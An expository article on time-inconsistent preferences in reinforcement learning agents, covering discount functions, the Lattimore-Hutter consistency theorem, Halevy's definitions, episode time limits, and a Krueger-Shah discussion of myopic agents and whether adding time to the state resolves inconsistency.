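# Time-inconsistent preferences in reinforcement learning agents and how agents infer elapsed time

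## Agents, states and the question of whether time belongs in the state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn to act well by trial and error. The system, called an agent, takes actions, observes what follows and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The standard way of weighing future rewards guarantees that the plan that looks best today will still look best tomorrow. Some agents instead have time-inconsistent preferences, which means they will later want to abandon the plan they now rank best, even if they learn nothing new. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a standard human example, in which someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, thirty days later, prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

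A common reply is that such conflicts come from an incomplete description of the agent's situation. If the description includes the current time, the apparent reversal becomes a single stable preference that depends on the date. Whether this reply works depends on what counts as a "state" and who has access to it.

### A robot with a battery

Most reinforcement learning research starts from the model in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and the next state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The model is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, so that knowing the earlier history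 would not improve the prediction.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or (when the charge is low) go home and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1, and a flat battery earns a reward of -3 because somebody has to rescue the robot. Sutton and Barto leave the other quantities as letters. Suppose that a search brings in 3 cans on average, a wait brings in 1, and a search has an even chance of lowering the charge by a level. Then the whole process fits in a small table.

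| Charge | Action | What follows | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high or low, with equal chances | 3 |
| high | wait | high | 1 |
| low | search | half the time low, with 3 cans; half the time a flat battery, a rescue and a high charge | 0 |
| low | wait | low | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 0 |

The robot's best action depends on how it adds up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual objective is the discounted sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it at 90 per cent, and the one after that at 81 per cent. Any such set of weights, whatever its shape, is called a discount function. According to Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, γ can be read as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a trick that keeps an infinite sum finite.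 The survival reading gives a sense of how far ahead the agent looks. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) puts the effective horizon at 1/(1 − γ), which is ten steps for γ = 0.9. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and textbooks call the agent "myopic".

With γ = 0.9, the robot's best policy is to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low. Starting from a low charge, this policy yields an expected discounted total of about 18.6 cans, compared with 17.8 if the robot waits for one step first and 17.7 if it risks a search first. The policy does not depend on the time, so the robot does not need a clock. The same survey notes that any discounted MDP of this standard kind has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and never changes.

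Suppose instead that there is no discounting and the office closes for good at a known step. If the battery is low and one step remains, the robot should wait and collect 1 can, because it would have no time to use a recharged battery. If two steps remain, it should recharge and then search, which yields 3 cans, while either alternative would average 2. The best action differs even though the battery is low in both cases, so a policy based only on the battery level cannot be optimal. Adding the current time step to the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP again. The robot also never changes its plan, which from the start was to recharge early and wait at the end. Behaviour that varies with time therefore does not by itself show that an agent's preferences are inconsistent.

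Sutton and Barto's textbook fully allows adding time to the state. It describes the Markov condition as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state", so if some fact about the past matters for the future, the state has to contain it. The textbook also points out that time steps need not match fixed intervals of real time. A robot's search might take twenty minutes and its recharge two hours. The step count, which is the number of decisions the robot has taken, can therefore drift away from clock time, which is the duration that has passed in the world. This difference matters in an office that closes at a set clock time.

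### When the agent has to infer the state

So far, the robot has read its state from a gauge. Real systems often have no gauge for the things that matter. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they may instead need memory, networks that carry information from one step to the next, or explicit estimates of the hidden state.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) distinguishes the state of the world, *w*, from the agent's internal state, *z*. The agent updates *z* after each action *a* and new observation *o* by the rule *z*ₜ₊₁ = SU(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁). The policy takes *z* as input and has no direct access to *w*. An MDP is the special case in which the observation completely reveals the world's state, so *o*, *w* and *z* coincide.

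Without its gauge, the robot can no longer observe its true state. After one search from a full charge, the battery is as likely to be low as high. The robot has to rely on its observed history, which consists of the actions it took and the observations it received. The full history also includes events the robot did not observe. As long as the robot remembers how often it has searched, it can use its observed history to form a belief state, which assigns probabilities to the possible true states.

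The robot's first search after a charge never drains the battery. Its second does so a quarter of the time, and its third, if it gets that far, a third of the time. A robot whose state leaves out the battery would conclude that searching grows more dangerous as time passes, although the rules in the table never change. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* states more generally that hidden states can make data look as if they depend on history and come from changing rules, even when the underlying process has fixed rules and does not depend on history.

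"Including the time in the state" is therefore ambiguous, because "the state" can mean the world's state *w* or the agent's internal state *z*. A modeller can easily add a clock reading to *w*, but this does not guarantee that *z* contains the right time.

### Krueger and Shah on the million-year horizon

This ambiguity surfaced in an exchange between two AI researchers, David Krueger and Rohin Shah, in the comments on a post Krueger published on the AI Alignment Forum on 12 June 2019. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (Krueger, 2019) discussed the idea that as AI systems become more capable, they tend to become more rational, in the sense of pursuing goals by weighing consequences. Krueger suspected that a strong version of this idea was wrong. If so, designers might be able to build very intelligent systems and still control them by limiting their rationality, for instance by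 making them myopic.

Shah doubted that "rational" meant much beyond "competently goal-directed". Krueger answered with an example meant to separate the two: an AI system with a finite horizon of a million years and no other restrictions. Such a system might have time-inconsistent preferences, and be irrational in that sense, while pursuing its goals with extreme competence. Shah thought that a superintelligent system of this kind would be both rational and competent. Krueger then shrank the horizon to a hundred-millionth of a second, or to zero. At zero, Shah replied, the system would be "basically a rock", and at a hundred-millionth of a second it would merely have strange preferences. (On zero they were counting differently. Krueger had in mind the myopic agent with γ = 0, which does act, for the sake of its next reward, and Shah accepted the correction.)

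Krueger assumed that many people would find time-inconsistent preferences irrational on their face. Shah responded with examples of ordinary human wishes: to win at least one Olympic medal, with further medals mattering less; to be the youngest person to achieve something; to eat ice cream in the next half hour and not care much afterwards. The value of a medal depends on the medals already won, and the value of ice cream depends on the time, yet neither wish seems foolish. Shah foresaw the objection that one could restate all of these as preferences about states. But one could also restate Krueger's example that way, "by including the current time in the state", just as the can-collecting robot needed the time in its state when the office had a closing time.

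Krueger did object, but on different grounds. Krueger argued that a designer cannot realistically put the current time into the state, only "an impression of what the current time is", formed from past and current observations, and accused Shah of ignoring "an epistemic/indexical problem". The problem is epistemic because it concerns what the agent can know. It is indexical because "now", like "here", refers to something different each time it is used, so someone reading even a complete chronicle of the world could not tell from it which line describes the present.

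Shah replied that, by that standard, "win at least one medal" does not depend on the state either, because the state cannot realistically include whether Alice has won a medal, only an impression of whether she has. This is an effective reply to Krueger because it shows that time is not a special case, but it does not show that impressions are good enough. Someone who shares Krueger's worry could accept the comparison and conclude that both sorts of preference are problematic. The two cases also differ in a way that neither Shah nor Krueger raised. Once Alice has won a medal, a reliable record of it stays true, whereas a record of the time is out of date as soon as the agent makes it, and the agent needs another way to tell how far out of date it is.

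An agent can store the record outside itself. Krueger's post mentioned a learning agent without memory that stored information in its surroundings, and a commenter named Buck pointed to an example in OpenAI's blog post on Roboschool, its robot simulator. The policy had no internal state, and OpenAI's researchers believed that the simulated robot sometimes used its arms to store information.

Krueger's second argument, which does not depend on ignorance of the time, concerned AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. From talking to people who work on AIXI and looking at their papers, Krueger had the impression that its finite-horizon variants have time-inconsistent preferences even though they condition on their entire interaction history, which "basically provides an encoding of time". The literature supports this for agents that plan a constant number of cycles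 ahead. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, warned that such planning can produce "agents that change their mind", and the agents that Lattimore and Hutter analyse can do so even with access to their whole interaction history. By contrast, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) adopts a fixed finite lifetime because it keeps the agent consistent. AIXI leaves the choice of horizon open, and *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's exposition of the model, describes that choice as its only significant arbitrary element.

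Shah realized from the mention of AIXI that they had been talking about different agents. Shah had been picturing one that initially cares about the next five seconds, after two seconds cares about the remaining three, and after seven seconds cares about nothing. Krueger's agent always cares about the next five seconds, so after two seconds its goals extend to the seventh second. Shah agreed that this agent's preferences are time-inconsistent, and that it seems less rational and less competently goal-directed. Kaelbling and colleagues had already described both uses of a finite horizon in 1996. The agent may plan for *h* steps, then for *h* − 1, and so on down to its last step, or it may plan for *h* steps every time, which engineers call receding-horizon control.

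Much of the dispute was about wording. A million-year horizon can end on a fixed date or roll forward with the agent, and so can "the next half hour" in the wish for ice cream. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, joked that an agent that cares only about the next hour (a rolling horizon) will build a helper that cares only about the first hour after the helper's creation (a fixed one). Aeons later, the helper will have taken over the universe and be devoting its resources to time travel and to "worrying that its clock is wrong". Krueger doubted that a completely myopic agent would build helpers at all, except incidentally. But any agent whose goals refer to a date has reason to worry that its clock is wrong.

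The thread ended with Shah's concession about moving horizons, but without agreement on how much weight to give an impression of the time. It left open whether putting the time into the state removes the conflict between present and later preferences for all agents or only for some, and how an agent with only its observations could work out the time. It also left open what an agent that never saw the race should do if Alice's medal matters to it.

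## What makes preferences inconsistent over time

Krueger and Shah's horizons, one that moves with the agent and one that ends on a fixed date, are two kinds of discount function, and the same question of consistency arises for all the others. The answer depends on whether and how the agent's weights on future rewards change when it reaches the next step and decides again.

### Joining a gym

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can go home, for a reward of 0, or buy a gym membership, for a reward of -1. If it buys the membership, it can then go home for 0 or exercise for -16. If it exercises, it then receives benefits worth 30. The agent gives a reward *t* steps ahead the weight 1/(1 + *t*), so the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts half, and the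 third counts a third. These weights are called hyperbolic, and behavioural scientists often find that they fit human impatience better than the usual exponential, or geometric, weights 1, γ, γ², ….

Before joining, the agent values the whole plan at -1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Going home is worth 0, and joining without exercising is worth -1, so the agent buys the membership. Once it has joined, the exercise comes next and counts in full, so the rest of the plan is worth -16 + 30/2 = -1. Going home is still worth 0, so the agent goes home without using the membership it paid for, which is the outcome it ranked last before joining.

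Only the amount of exercise that a given benefit can offset has changed; the gym is the same and the agent has learned nothing. At the start, the benefit has a weight of 1/3 and the exercise a weight of 1/2, so a benefit of 30 makes up for 20 units of exercise. Once the agent has joined, the weights are 1/2 and 1, and the same benefit makes up for only 15. The gym requires 16 units, so the benefit outweighs the exercise at the start but not after joining. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which a short wait matters less the further away it is. With these weights, the factor for one extra step of delay is 1/2 at the very beginning but 10/11 nine steps later.

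With geometric weights, each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, however distant the reward is. An agent with γ = 0.6 values the whole plan at 0.2 before joining and the rest of the plan at 2 after joining, so it joins and then exercises. An agent with γ = 0.5 never joins.

Preferences are time-consistent if, in every environment the agent might face, a plan that is best at the start stays best at every later point it reaches. The definition covers every environment because an inconsistent agent can go a long time without changing its plan. If the benefit of exercise were 40 instead of 30, the hyperbolic agent would join and then exercise, so its behavior would not reveal the inconsistency.

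### Static reversals and changes of mind

Moghimi and colleagues borrow a simpler choice from earlier work on hyperbolic discounting in reinforcement learning. The agent chooses between $1 on day *t* and $1.10 a day later. With the gym agent's weights, counted in days, it prefers the $1 if *t* is 0 but the $1.10 if *t* is 365. Economists call this a static reversal because the agent judges both pairs at the same moment and has not yet changed its mind about either.

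On day 0, an agent with hyperbolic weights prefers $1.10 on day 366 to $1 on day 365. Whether it waits when day 365 arrives depends on how its weights change over the year. Under sliding discounting, the weights depend on the delay from now, so the agent resets them at every step. On day 365 the $1 is immediate, and the agent takes it despite its original plan to wait. Under fixed-start discounting, each date's weight depends on its distance from a fixed starting point, in this case day 0. Day 365 keeps its weight of 1/366 and day 366 keeps 1/367, so the agent waits for the $1.10 as planned. Both agents use the same hyperbolic weights on day 0, so at that point they have the same preferences about all future rewards.

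*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) gives three definitions. Each requires a comparison between two dated payments to have the same result after something is shifted in time.

- Preferences are stationary if the comparison survives when both payments move by the same amount and the moment of judging stays put.
- They are time-invariant if it survives when the payments and the moment of judging all move together.
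- They are time-consistent if it survives when only the moment of judging moves and the payments keep their dates.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose that preferences are time-invariant and stationary, and that someone is comparing two dated payments. Moving both the payments and the moment of judging forward by a year doesn't change which payment is preferred, because preferences are time-invariant. Then moving the payments alone back by a year doesn't change it either, because preferences are stationary. The payments are now on their original dates and only the moment of judging has moved, so preferences are time-consistent. The other two cases work the same way, since each of the three shifts is a combination of the other two.

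| How the agent weighs rewards | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, with the same γ at every age | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic, sliding | no | yes | no |
| Hyperbolic, fixed start | no | no | yes |
| Geometric, but γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 as the agent ages | yes | no | no |

If an agent's preferences have any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency, they also have the third. Researchers often ask people to make all their choices on one day, and infer time inconsistency if preferences reverse when both rewards are delayed equally, which is called a static reversal. This inference is valid if preferences are time-invariant, meaning that they depend on how far away the rewards are and not on the calendar date. Halevy tested whether they are. First-year economics students in Vancouver chose between $100 immediately and various amounts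 a week later, and also between $100 in four weeks and various amounts in five. Four weeks later, they made the second choice again, with the $100 now available immediately. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 56 made time-consistent choices, but 15 of them had shown a static reversal. The other 61 were inconsistent, but 25 of them had shown no static reversal. A static test would therefore have misclassified 40 of the 117 students, or 38 if differences of one dollar are ignored.

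These counts describe choices, and it is harder to tell what they reveal about preferences. A student who planned to wait and then runs short of cash has learned something new, so the definition of inconsistency does not apply. Halevy found signs of this. Of the 37 students whose choices had become more impatient by the second session, 18 took every immediate payment on at least one list, out of 25 students who did so overall. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) shows that when people receive information between two choices, and their preferences have a single peak, the choices rule out time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one. Such reversals are rare in real data. With an artificial agent, the designer can fix the weights and hold the information constant, so it is easier to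 tell whether the agent's preferences are inconsistent.

Stationarity can also fail for reasons unrelated to impatience. In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz imagines someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not one every day. This person prefers wine to no wine today, but prefers no wine on day 10 because they know they will have some on day 9. This breaks stationarity, yet when day 10 comes, the person will still prefer to go without. By Halevy's result, time invariance must fail too, even though the person's tastes have not changed in any ordinary sense. Schwarz concludes that Halevy tacitly assumes that the value of a good on one date is independent of what comes before and after it, although Halevy denies this.

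Halevy's algebra does not need the assumption, because it only substitutes one comparison for another. But Schwarz is right that a failure of time invariance need not be a change of taste. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, restate the three properties for whole streams of future consumption and let the ranking of these streams depend on what the agent has already consumed. Any two properties still imply the third, and the wine drinker is then a consistent agent whose ranking depends on what they drank yesterday. Shah's athlete, who cares less about a second medal than about a first, is the same kind of agent.

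### A column of weights for each decision

The definitions so far cover all preferences over dated rewards. For agents that add up weighted rewards, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) state and prove a simple test of consistency in *General Time Consistent Discounting*. They let the agent use different weights at each step and collect them in a discount matrix, with one column per decision step. Here *d*ₖ(*t*) is the weight that the agent, when deciding at step *k*, puts on a reward at step *t*. The top corner of the gym agent's matrix looks like this.

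| Step of the reward | Deciding at step 1 | Deciding at step 2 | Deciding at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | past | past |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | past |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Sliding means that each column is the previous one shifted down a row. Under fixed-start discounting, each row would have the same number in every column.

The theorem is that preferences are time-consistent exactly when every column is proportional to the first column over the steps still to come, meaning that for each *k* there is a positive number αₖ such that *d*ₖ(*t*) = αₖ*d*₁(*t*) for every *t* ≥ *k*.

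To prove one direction, suppose the columns are proportional. When the agent reaches step *k*, its past rewards are the same whatever it does next, so only rewards from step *k* onwards can affect its choice. Column *k* gives each of these rewards αₖ times its weight in the first column, so the value of every remaining plan is also multiplied by αₖ. Since αₖ is positive, the ranking of the plans stays the same.

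For the other direction, suppose that column *k* is not proportional to column 1 over the remaining steps. We need to build an environment in which the agent changes its plan. There are two cases.

1. At some step, one column has a weight of zero and the other a positive weight. Offer the agent a choice between a reward at that step and nothing. It is indifferent when it uses one column and wants the reward when it uses the other, so the best plans differ.
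2. The zeros match. Then there must be two steps, *t*₁ and a later *t*₂, at which all the weights are positive but the ratio *d*(*t*₂)/*d*(*t*₁) is different in the two columns. Pick a number *r* between the two ratios, and offer the agent a choice, to be made at step *k*, between a reward of *r* at *t*₁ and a reward of 1 at *t*₂. The column with the smaller ratio favours the earlier reward, and the column with the larger ratio favours the later one. The agent plans one thing at step 1 and does the other at step *k*.

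The gym is an environment of the second kind, with a penalty in place of the earlier reward. The weight of step 3 relative to step 2 is 2/3 in the first column and 1/2 in the second. The ratio of the penalty for exercising to its benefit is 16/30, or about 0.53, which is between those two weights.

### Strotz's result

Economists described sliding discounting much earlier. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, noted that a person might give extra weight to the pleasure of drinking champagne next 26 September because the date is a certain distance away or because it is their birthday. Only the weight that comes from distance changes as the day approaches. Strotz found that earlier writers commonly overlooked this distinction because it makes no difference in a theory that treats the present date as fixed.

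Strotz then found that, of the weights based on distance, only geometric ones would let a person keep to a plan. This follows from the theorem. Under sliding discounting, the second column is the first moved down by a row, so *d*₂(*t* + 1) = *d*₁(*t*). If preferences are consistent, the second column is also proportional to the first, so *d*₂(*t* + 1) = α*d*₁(*t* + 1) for some positive α. Together these give *d*₁(*t* + 1) = *d*₁(*t*)/α. Each weight is therefore the previous one multiplied by the constant 1/α, which is γ.

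Strotz considered a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over continuous time. The best plan equalises the weighted value of a little extra consumption at all dates, so the plan's shape around any date depends on the percentage rate at which the weights are falling there. For the same date, a plan made next year uses the rate at a distance one year shorter than a plan made today. The plans agree for every date and every moment of replanning only if the rate is the same at all distances. Strotz gave the example that, with geometric weights, the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so the consumer makes the same decision twice. *A Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Optimal Control Problem in an Infinite Time Horizon* (2025) makes the corresponding point for randomly evolving systems under continuous control, where non-geometric weights generally lead to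 inconsistency.

The completely myopic agent from Krueger's post, with γ = 0, is an awkward exception. At step 1 it puts no weight on step 2, and at step 2 it puts full weight on that step, so its columns are not proportional and it fails the test. But it never abandons a plan that it strictly preferred, because at step 1 it was indifferent to what happened at step 2.

Skalse and Abate write that only exponential discounting is temporally consistent, whereas Moghimi and colleagues train agents with hyperbolic weights and call them time-consistent. These claims are compatible because Skalse and Abate measure delay from the agent's current time, while Moghimi and colleagues measure it from the start of the task. Under fixed-start discounting, a designer can choose any first column and copy it across the matrix, and the theorem guarantees consistency. However, the agent then has to know how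 much time has passed since the start, because its choices depend on it.

A group can face the same choice between sliding and fixed-start weights even if each of its members discounts geometrically. Suppose two business partners have an equal say, one with γ = 0.9 and the other with γ = 0.5. Their joint weight on a reward *t* steps ahead is the average of 0.9ᵗ and 0.5ᵗ, which is not geometric. If they return to an equal say at every step, their joint preferences are time-invariant but inconsistent. Millner and Heal show that the partnership is consistent only if each partner's influence shrinks in line with that partner's own discounting. After five steps, the patient partner would have about 95 per cent of the say, and the impatient partner may object. Millner and Heal think this can still be a reasonable way to run a group, since it amounts to fixing each partner's share once and applying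 it to their whole lifetimes.

### Postponing a reward forever

The theorem also shows that an agent with sliding weights is inconsistent if it always cares equally about the next *H* steps and not at all about anything later. With *H* = 2, its first column gives steps 2, 3 and 4 the weights 1, 0, 0, and its second column gives them 1, 1, 0, which is not proportional. An agent that cares equally about every step up to a fixed last one is consistent, because until that step its columns all give the remaining steps the same weights.

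Lattimore and Hutter use the two-step agent to show how bad inconsistency can be. At every step, the agent can stop and collect a reward or move on and collect nothing. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. After stopping, the agent receives no more rewards.

At step 1, the agent compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step. Both are within its horizon and have the same weight, so it moves on, intending to stop at step 2. At step 2, its horizon also includes the 3/4 at step 3, so it moves on again. This repeats at every step, so the agent never collects a reward, even though it always has a sensible plan to collect one at the next step.

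An agent with γ = 0.9 does better. Seen from step 1, stopping at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 is worth 0.5, 0.6, about 0.61 and about 0.58, so it plans to stop at step 3 and does. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps stops at step 10 and collects 10/11. (An agent that gave equal weight to all steps without end would also have trouble here, but not because it changes its mind. For every stopping time there is a better one, so it has no best plan to begin with. Lattimore and Hutter exclude such cases by assumption.)

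The two-step agent is naive, meaning it replans at every step as if its later selves will follow the plan. If it could predict what they would do, it could choose a plan that none of them would have reason to abandon.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, reproduced endless postponement in a simulation. Their agent knew exactly how its environment worked, so it could not learn anything that would justify a change of plan. At each of 200 steps, it could take a reward of 4 or make progress along a six-step route that paid 1,000 at the end. At one of the eleven hyperbolic settings they tried, the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then start the long route, so it never started. It earned 792 in total, whereas always following the long route would have earned 33,000. At the other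 ten settings, the agent kept to its plans, although all of these weights were inconsistent by the theorem's standard. With geometric weights, the agent kept to its plans at every setting.

Lamont and colleagues also tried weights of the form *t* to the power of -β, where *t* is the date counted from the start. These fixed-start weights make the agent more patient as it ages, because one extra step of delay matters less at step 100 than at step 2. For about the first 100 steps, the agent took the small reward. Then it began to take the long route some of the time, and eventually it took only that route. Although its behaviour changed completely over its lifetime, it always did what it had planned a step earlier.

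### Almost consistent weights

No real system computes its weights perfectly, but Lattimore and Hutter prove that a small departure from proportional columns cannot lead to something like endless postponement. They measure the damage by the agent's regret at step 1, which is the value of the best plan minus the value of what the naive agent will really do, both calculated from the first column.

Suppose that every reward is between 0 and 1. Let Δₖ be the total difference between columns *k* and *k* + 1, which one finds by adding up the sizes of the gaps |*d*ₖ(*t*) - *d*ₖ₊₁(*t*)| over all steps *t* after *k*. Choose a small number ε, and let *T* be the first step from which the agent could expect to earn at most ε more by the first column's weights, whatever it did. Then

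regret ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T₋₁.

The columns need to be on a common scale for this to be informative. Geometric weights that restart at 1 in every column have large gaps even though the agent is consistent. Multiplying a column by a positive number never affects a choice, so the columns can be rescaled first.

The proof replaces the agent's original plan with its real behaviour one step at a time. Let plan *k* be to do what the agent will really do before step *k*, and from then on to follow whatever is best by column *k*. Plan 1 is the agent's original plan. Plan *T* matches its real behaviour before step *T*, and anything after that is worth at most ε. The proof then bounds plan 1's lead over plan *T* in the first column. Switching to the second column's weights changes this lead by at most Δ₁, because the two plans take the same first action and no reward exceeds 1. By the second column's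 weights, plan 2 is at least as good as plan 1, so replacing plan 1 with plan 2 cannot reduce the lead. Switching to the third column changes the lead by at most Δ₂, and so on. After *T* - 1 switches, plan *T* is compared with itself, so the lead is zero.

For the two-step agent, the differences add up to 2. That is also the most it could earn in the two steps it cares about, so the bound does not guarantee that it earns anything, as expected for an agent that can lose everything. A bound based on these differences alone cannot be much better, as Lattimore and Hutter show by constructing an environment in which an agent's regret comes arbitrarily close to the sum of the differences.

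The bound is more useful for an agent that is inconsistent only because it cannot look far ahead. If an agent has γ = 0.9 but ignores everything beyond the next *N* steps, neighbouring columns differ only in the entry for the step that has just entered the horizon, and that entry is small if *N* is large. With *N* = 10, the regret is at most about 2.3, out of a possible total of 6.5. With *N* = 50, it is at most about 0.05 out of 9.9. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead also have a rolling horizon, often without any discounting to shrink the new entries. Lattimore and Hutter note that these programs seldom show serious inconsistency in practice, presumably because few games keep offering a slightly larger reward for waiting one more move.

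## When adding time to the state removes the inconsistency and when it does not

Shah replied to Krueger that a preference that seems to change over time becomes an ordinary preference about states once the state includes the current time. Here is the argument with the missing steps filled in.

1. If an agent changes its mind without learning anything, its ranking of plans must depend on the date.
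2. A modeller can put anything the ranking depends on into the state, including the date.
3. In an MDP, a plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal in every state it reaches.
4. So an agent whose state includes the date never has a reason to abandon its best plan.

We assume for now that the agent's clock is always right, so Krueger's worry about mere impressions of the time does not arise. It is then hard to deny that the ranking depends on the date or that a modeller can record the date, and the weak point is the claim about MDPs.

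In an MDP, a plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal in every state it reaches. If another continuation were better from one of those states, switching to it there would also improve the plan as judged from the start, so the original plan would not have been optimal. This argument assumes that an improvement judged at a later date is also an improvement judged from the start, which is true in an MDP because the same objective applies at every date. An agent that weighs rewards differently at each step may have several objectives, and adding the date to the state does not combine them into one. The argument therefore works only for agents whose weights at different steps already express a single objective, which by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem means that their columns of weights are proportional.

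### Time limits

The office that closes at a known step has a time limit. Time limits are common in reinforcement learning because researchers usually train agents in episodes of a fixed length. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues observed in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that the field had largely overlooked the need to tell agents how much of the episode was left, although control theorists had long known about it.

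Their simplest example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every further step. In a ten-step episode, the best plan is to stay for nine steps and jump on the last, for a total of 1. Jumping immediately would give a total of -8. An agent that cannot tell the steps apart must treat every step in A alike, so its best policy is never to jump.

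Leaving time out of the state also interferes with learning. To an agent that can't observe the time, the end of an episode looks like a random event whose probability depends on the agent's behaviour. If the agent spends a ten-step episode in its starting state, the episode seems to end there with a probability of one in ten, but if it always leaves at once, the episode never seems to end there. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid world with three-step episodes in which the best policy does not depend on the time. The agent that couldn't observe the time still learned a bad policy, heading for the nearest goal even when it could not get there in time.

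Pardo and colleagues then trained simulated robots on 19 control tasks with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and gave some of them the remaining time as an extra input. On several tasks, the robots with this input learned more reliably and earned more reward. The difference was clearest when future rewards were not discounted, and learning often broke down in robots that lacked the input. A one-legged hopping robot learned to throw itself forward and fall just as its time ran out, which gained it some extra distance.

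The fall makes sense only if the task ends at the time limit. Researchers often impose a limit just to give the agent varied experience, although they want it to keep going indefinitely. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues leave the time out of the state, and when an episode is cut short, the agent adds an estimate of the rewards it would have collected afterward. A hopper trained this way in 200-step episodes could hop for at least a million steps. Whether the time belongs in the state therefore depends on whether the designer wants the agent to perform well up to the limit or indefinitely.

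None of these agents had conflicting preferences to begin with. A fixed last step produces consistent weights, so the agent in situation A has the same preferences on the ninth step as on the first, but it could not act on them without a clock.

### Weights counted from a fixed start

The date matters under a time limit because rewards stop, and under fixed-start discounting because the agent's patience changes. Let *d*ₜ = 1/(1 + *t*) be the weight of a reward on date *t*, counting from date 0. Suppose that on each of dates 0, 2 and 4, the agent can take a reward of 1 now or 1.6 one step later.

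To find the best plan, let *Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* on date *t* and acting optimally afterwards, in units of a reward received on date *t*. A reward on the next date is worth *d*ₜ₊₁/*d*ₜ of these units, so

*Q*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + (*d*ₜ₊₁/*d*ₜ) × the average of max *Q*ₜ₊₁(*s*′, *a*′),

where *R* is the immediate reward, the maximum is over the next action *a*′, and the average is over the possible next states *s*′. An equation of this kind, which links the value of one step to the value of the next, is called a Bellman equation. The agent can solve it by starting at the last date and working backwards. With geometric weights, the one-step factor *d*ₜ₊₁/*d*ₜ is always γ, so without a time limit the date drops out. With hyperbolic weights, the factor rises over time and the best response to the offer changes.

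| Date of the offer | One-step factor | Value of 1 now | Value of 1.6 one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 5/6 | 1 | 1.33 |

The agent should take the immediate reward on date 0 and wait on dates 2 and 4. On date 0, this plan is worth about 1.67, compared with 1.53 for always taking the immediate reward and 1.47 for always waiting. Choosing at random with the same odds each time is worth something between those two values. So no policy that ignores the date can be optimal, even though the offer never changes. On date 2, the agent waits as planned because the table contains the same numbers it used on date 0.

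Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive the equivalent equation for continuous time, where the best policy again depends on the date. They also interpret hyperbolic weights in a way that makes the fixed start seem natural. Suppose an agent discounts the future because something might end the task, at a rate that is constant but unknown. If its initial beliefs about this rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the probability that the task is still going at time *t* is exactly 1/(1 + *t*). The longer the task continues, the lower the rate is likely to be, and by time *t* the agent's estimate of it has fallen to 1/(1 + *t*). Fixed-start weights take this evidence into account, while an agent that resets its weights at every step ignores it. Anyone who justifies hyperbolic weights by an unknown risk therefore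 has a reason to prefer the fixed start.

Hyperbolic weights cause a technical problem if the task has no end. Their one-step factor approaches 1, but the usual proof that a Bellman equation has a single solution requires the factor to stay below a fixed number less than 1. Moghimi and colleagues therefore assume a known last date. For endless tasks, they suggest capping the factor, so that the agent discounts hyperbolically at first and geometrically later.

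The reply to Krueger is therefore correct for fixed-start agents. Once the state includes the date, the apparent change in preferences is just the agent following a single plan. Moghimi and colleagues note that this amounts to pre-commitment, because the agent uses the weights from date 0 for every later decision.

### Weights that move with the agent

Suppose an agent with sliding discounting has the same hyperbolic weights and the same perfect clock. On date 0, it makes the same plan to take the immediate reward once and then wait on dates 2 and 4. On date 2, its weights start again at 1 and 1/2, so the immediate reward is worth 1 and the later one 0.8, and it takes the immediate reward. It does so again on date 4. The agent always knows the date, but its weights depend only on the delay from now.

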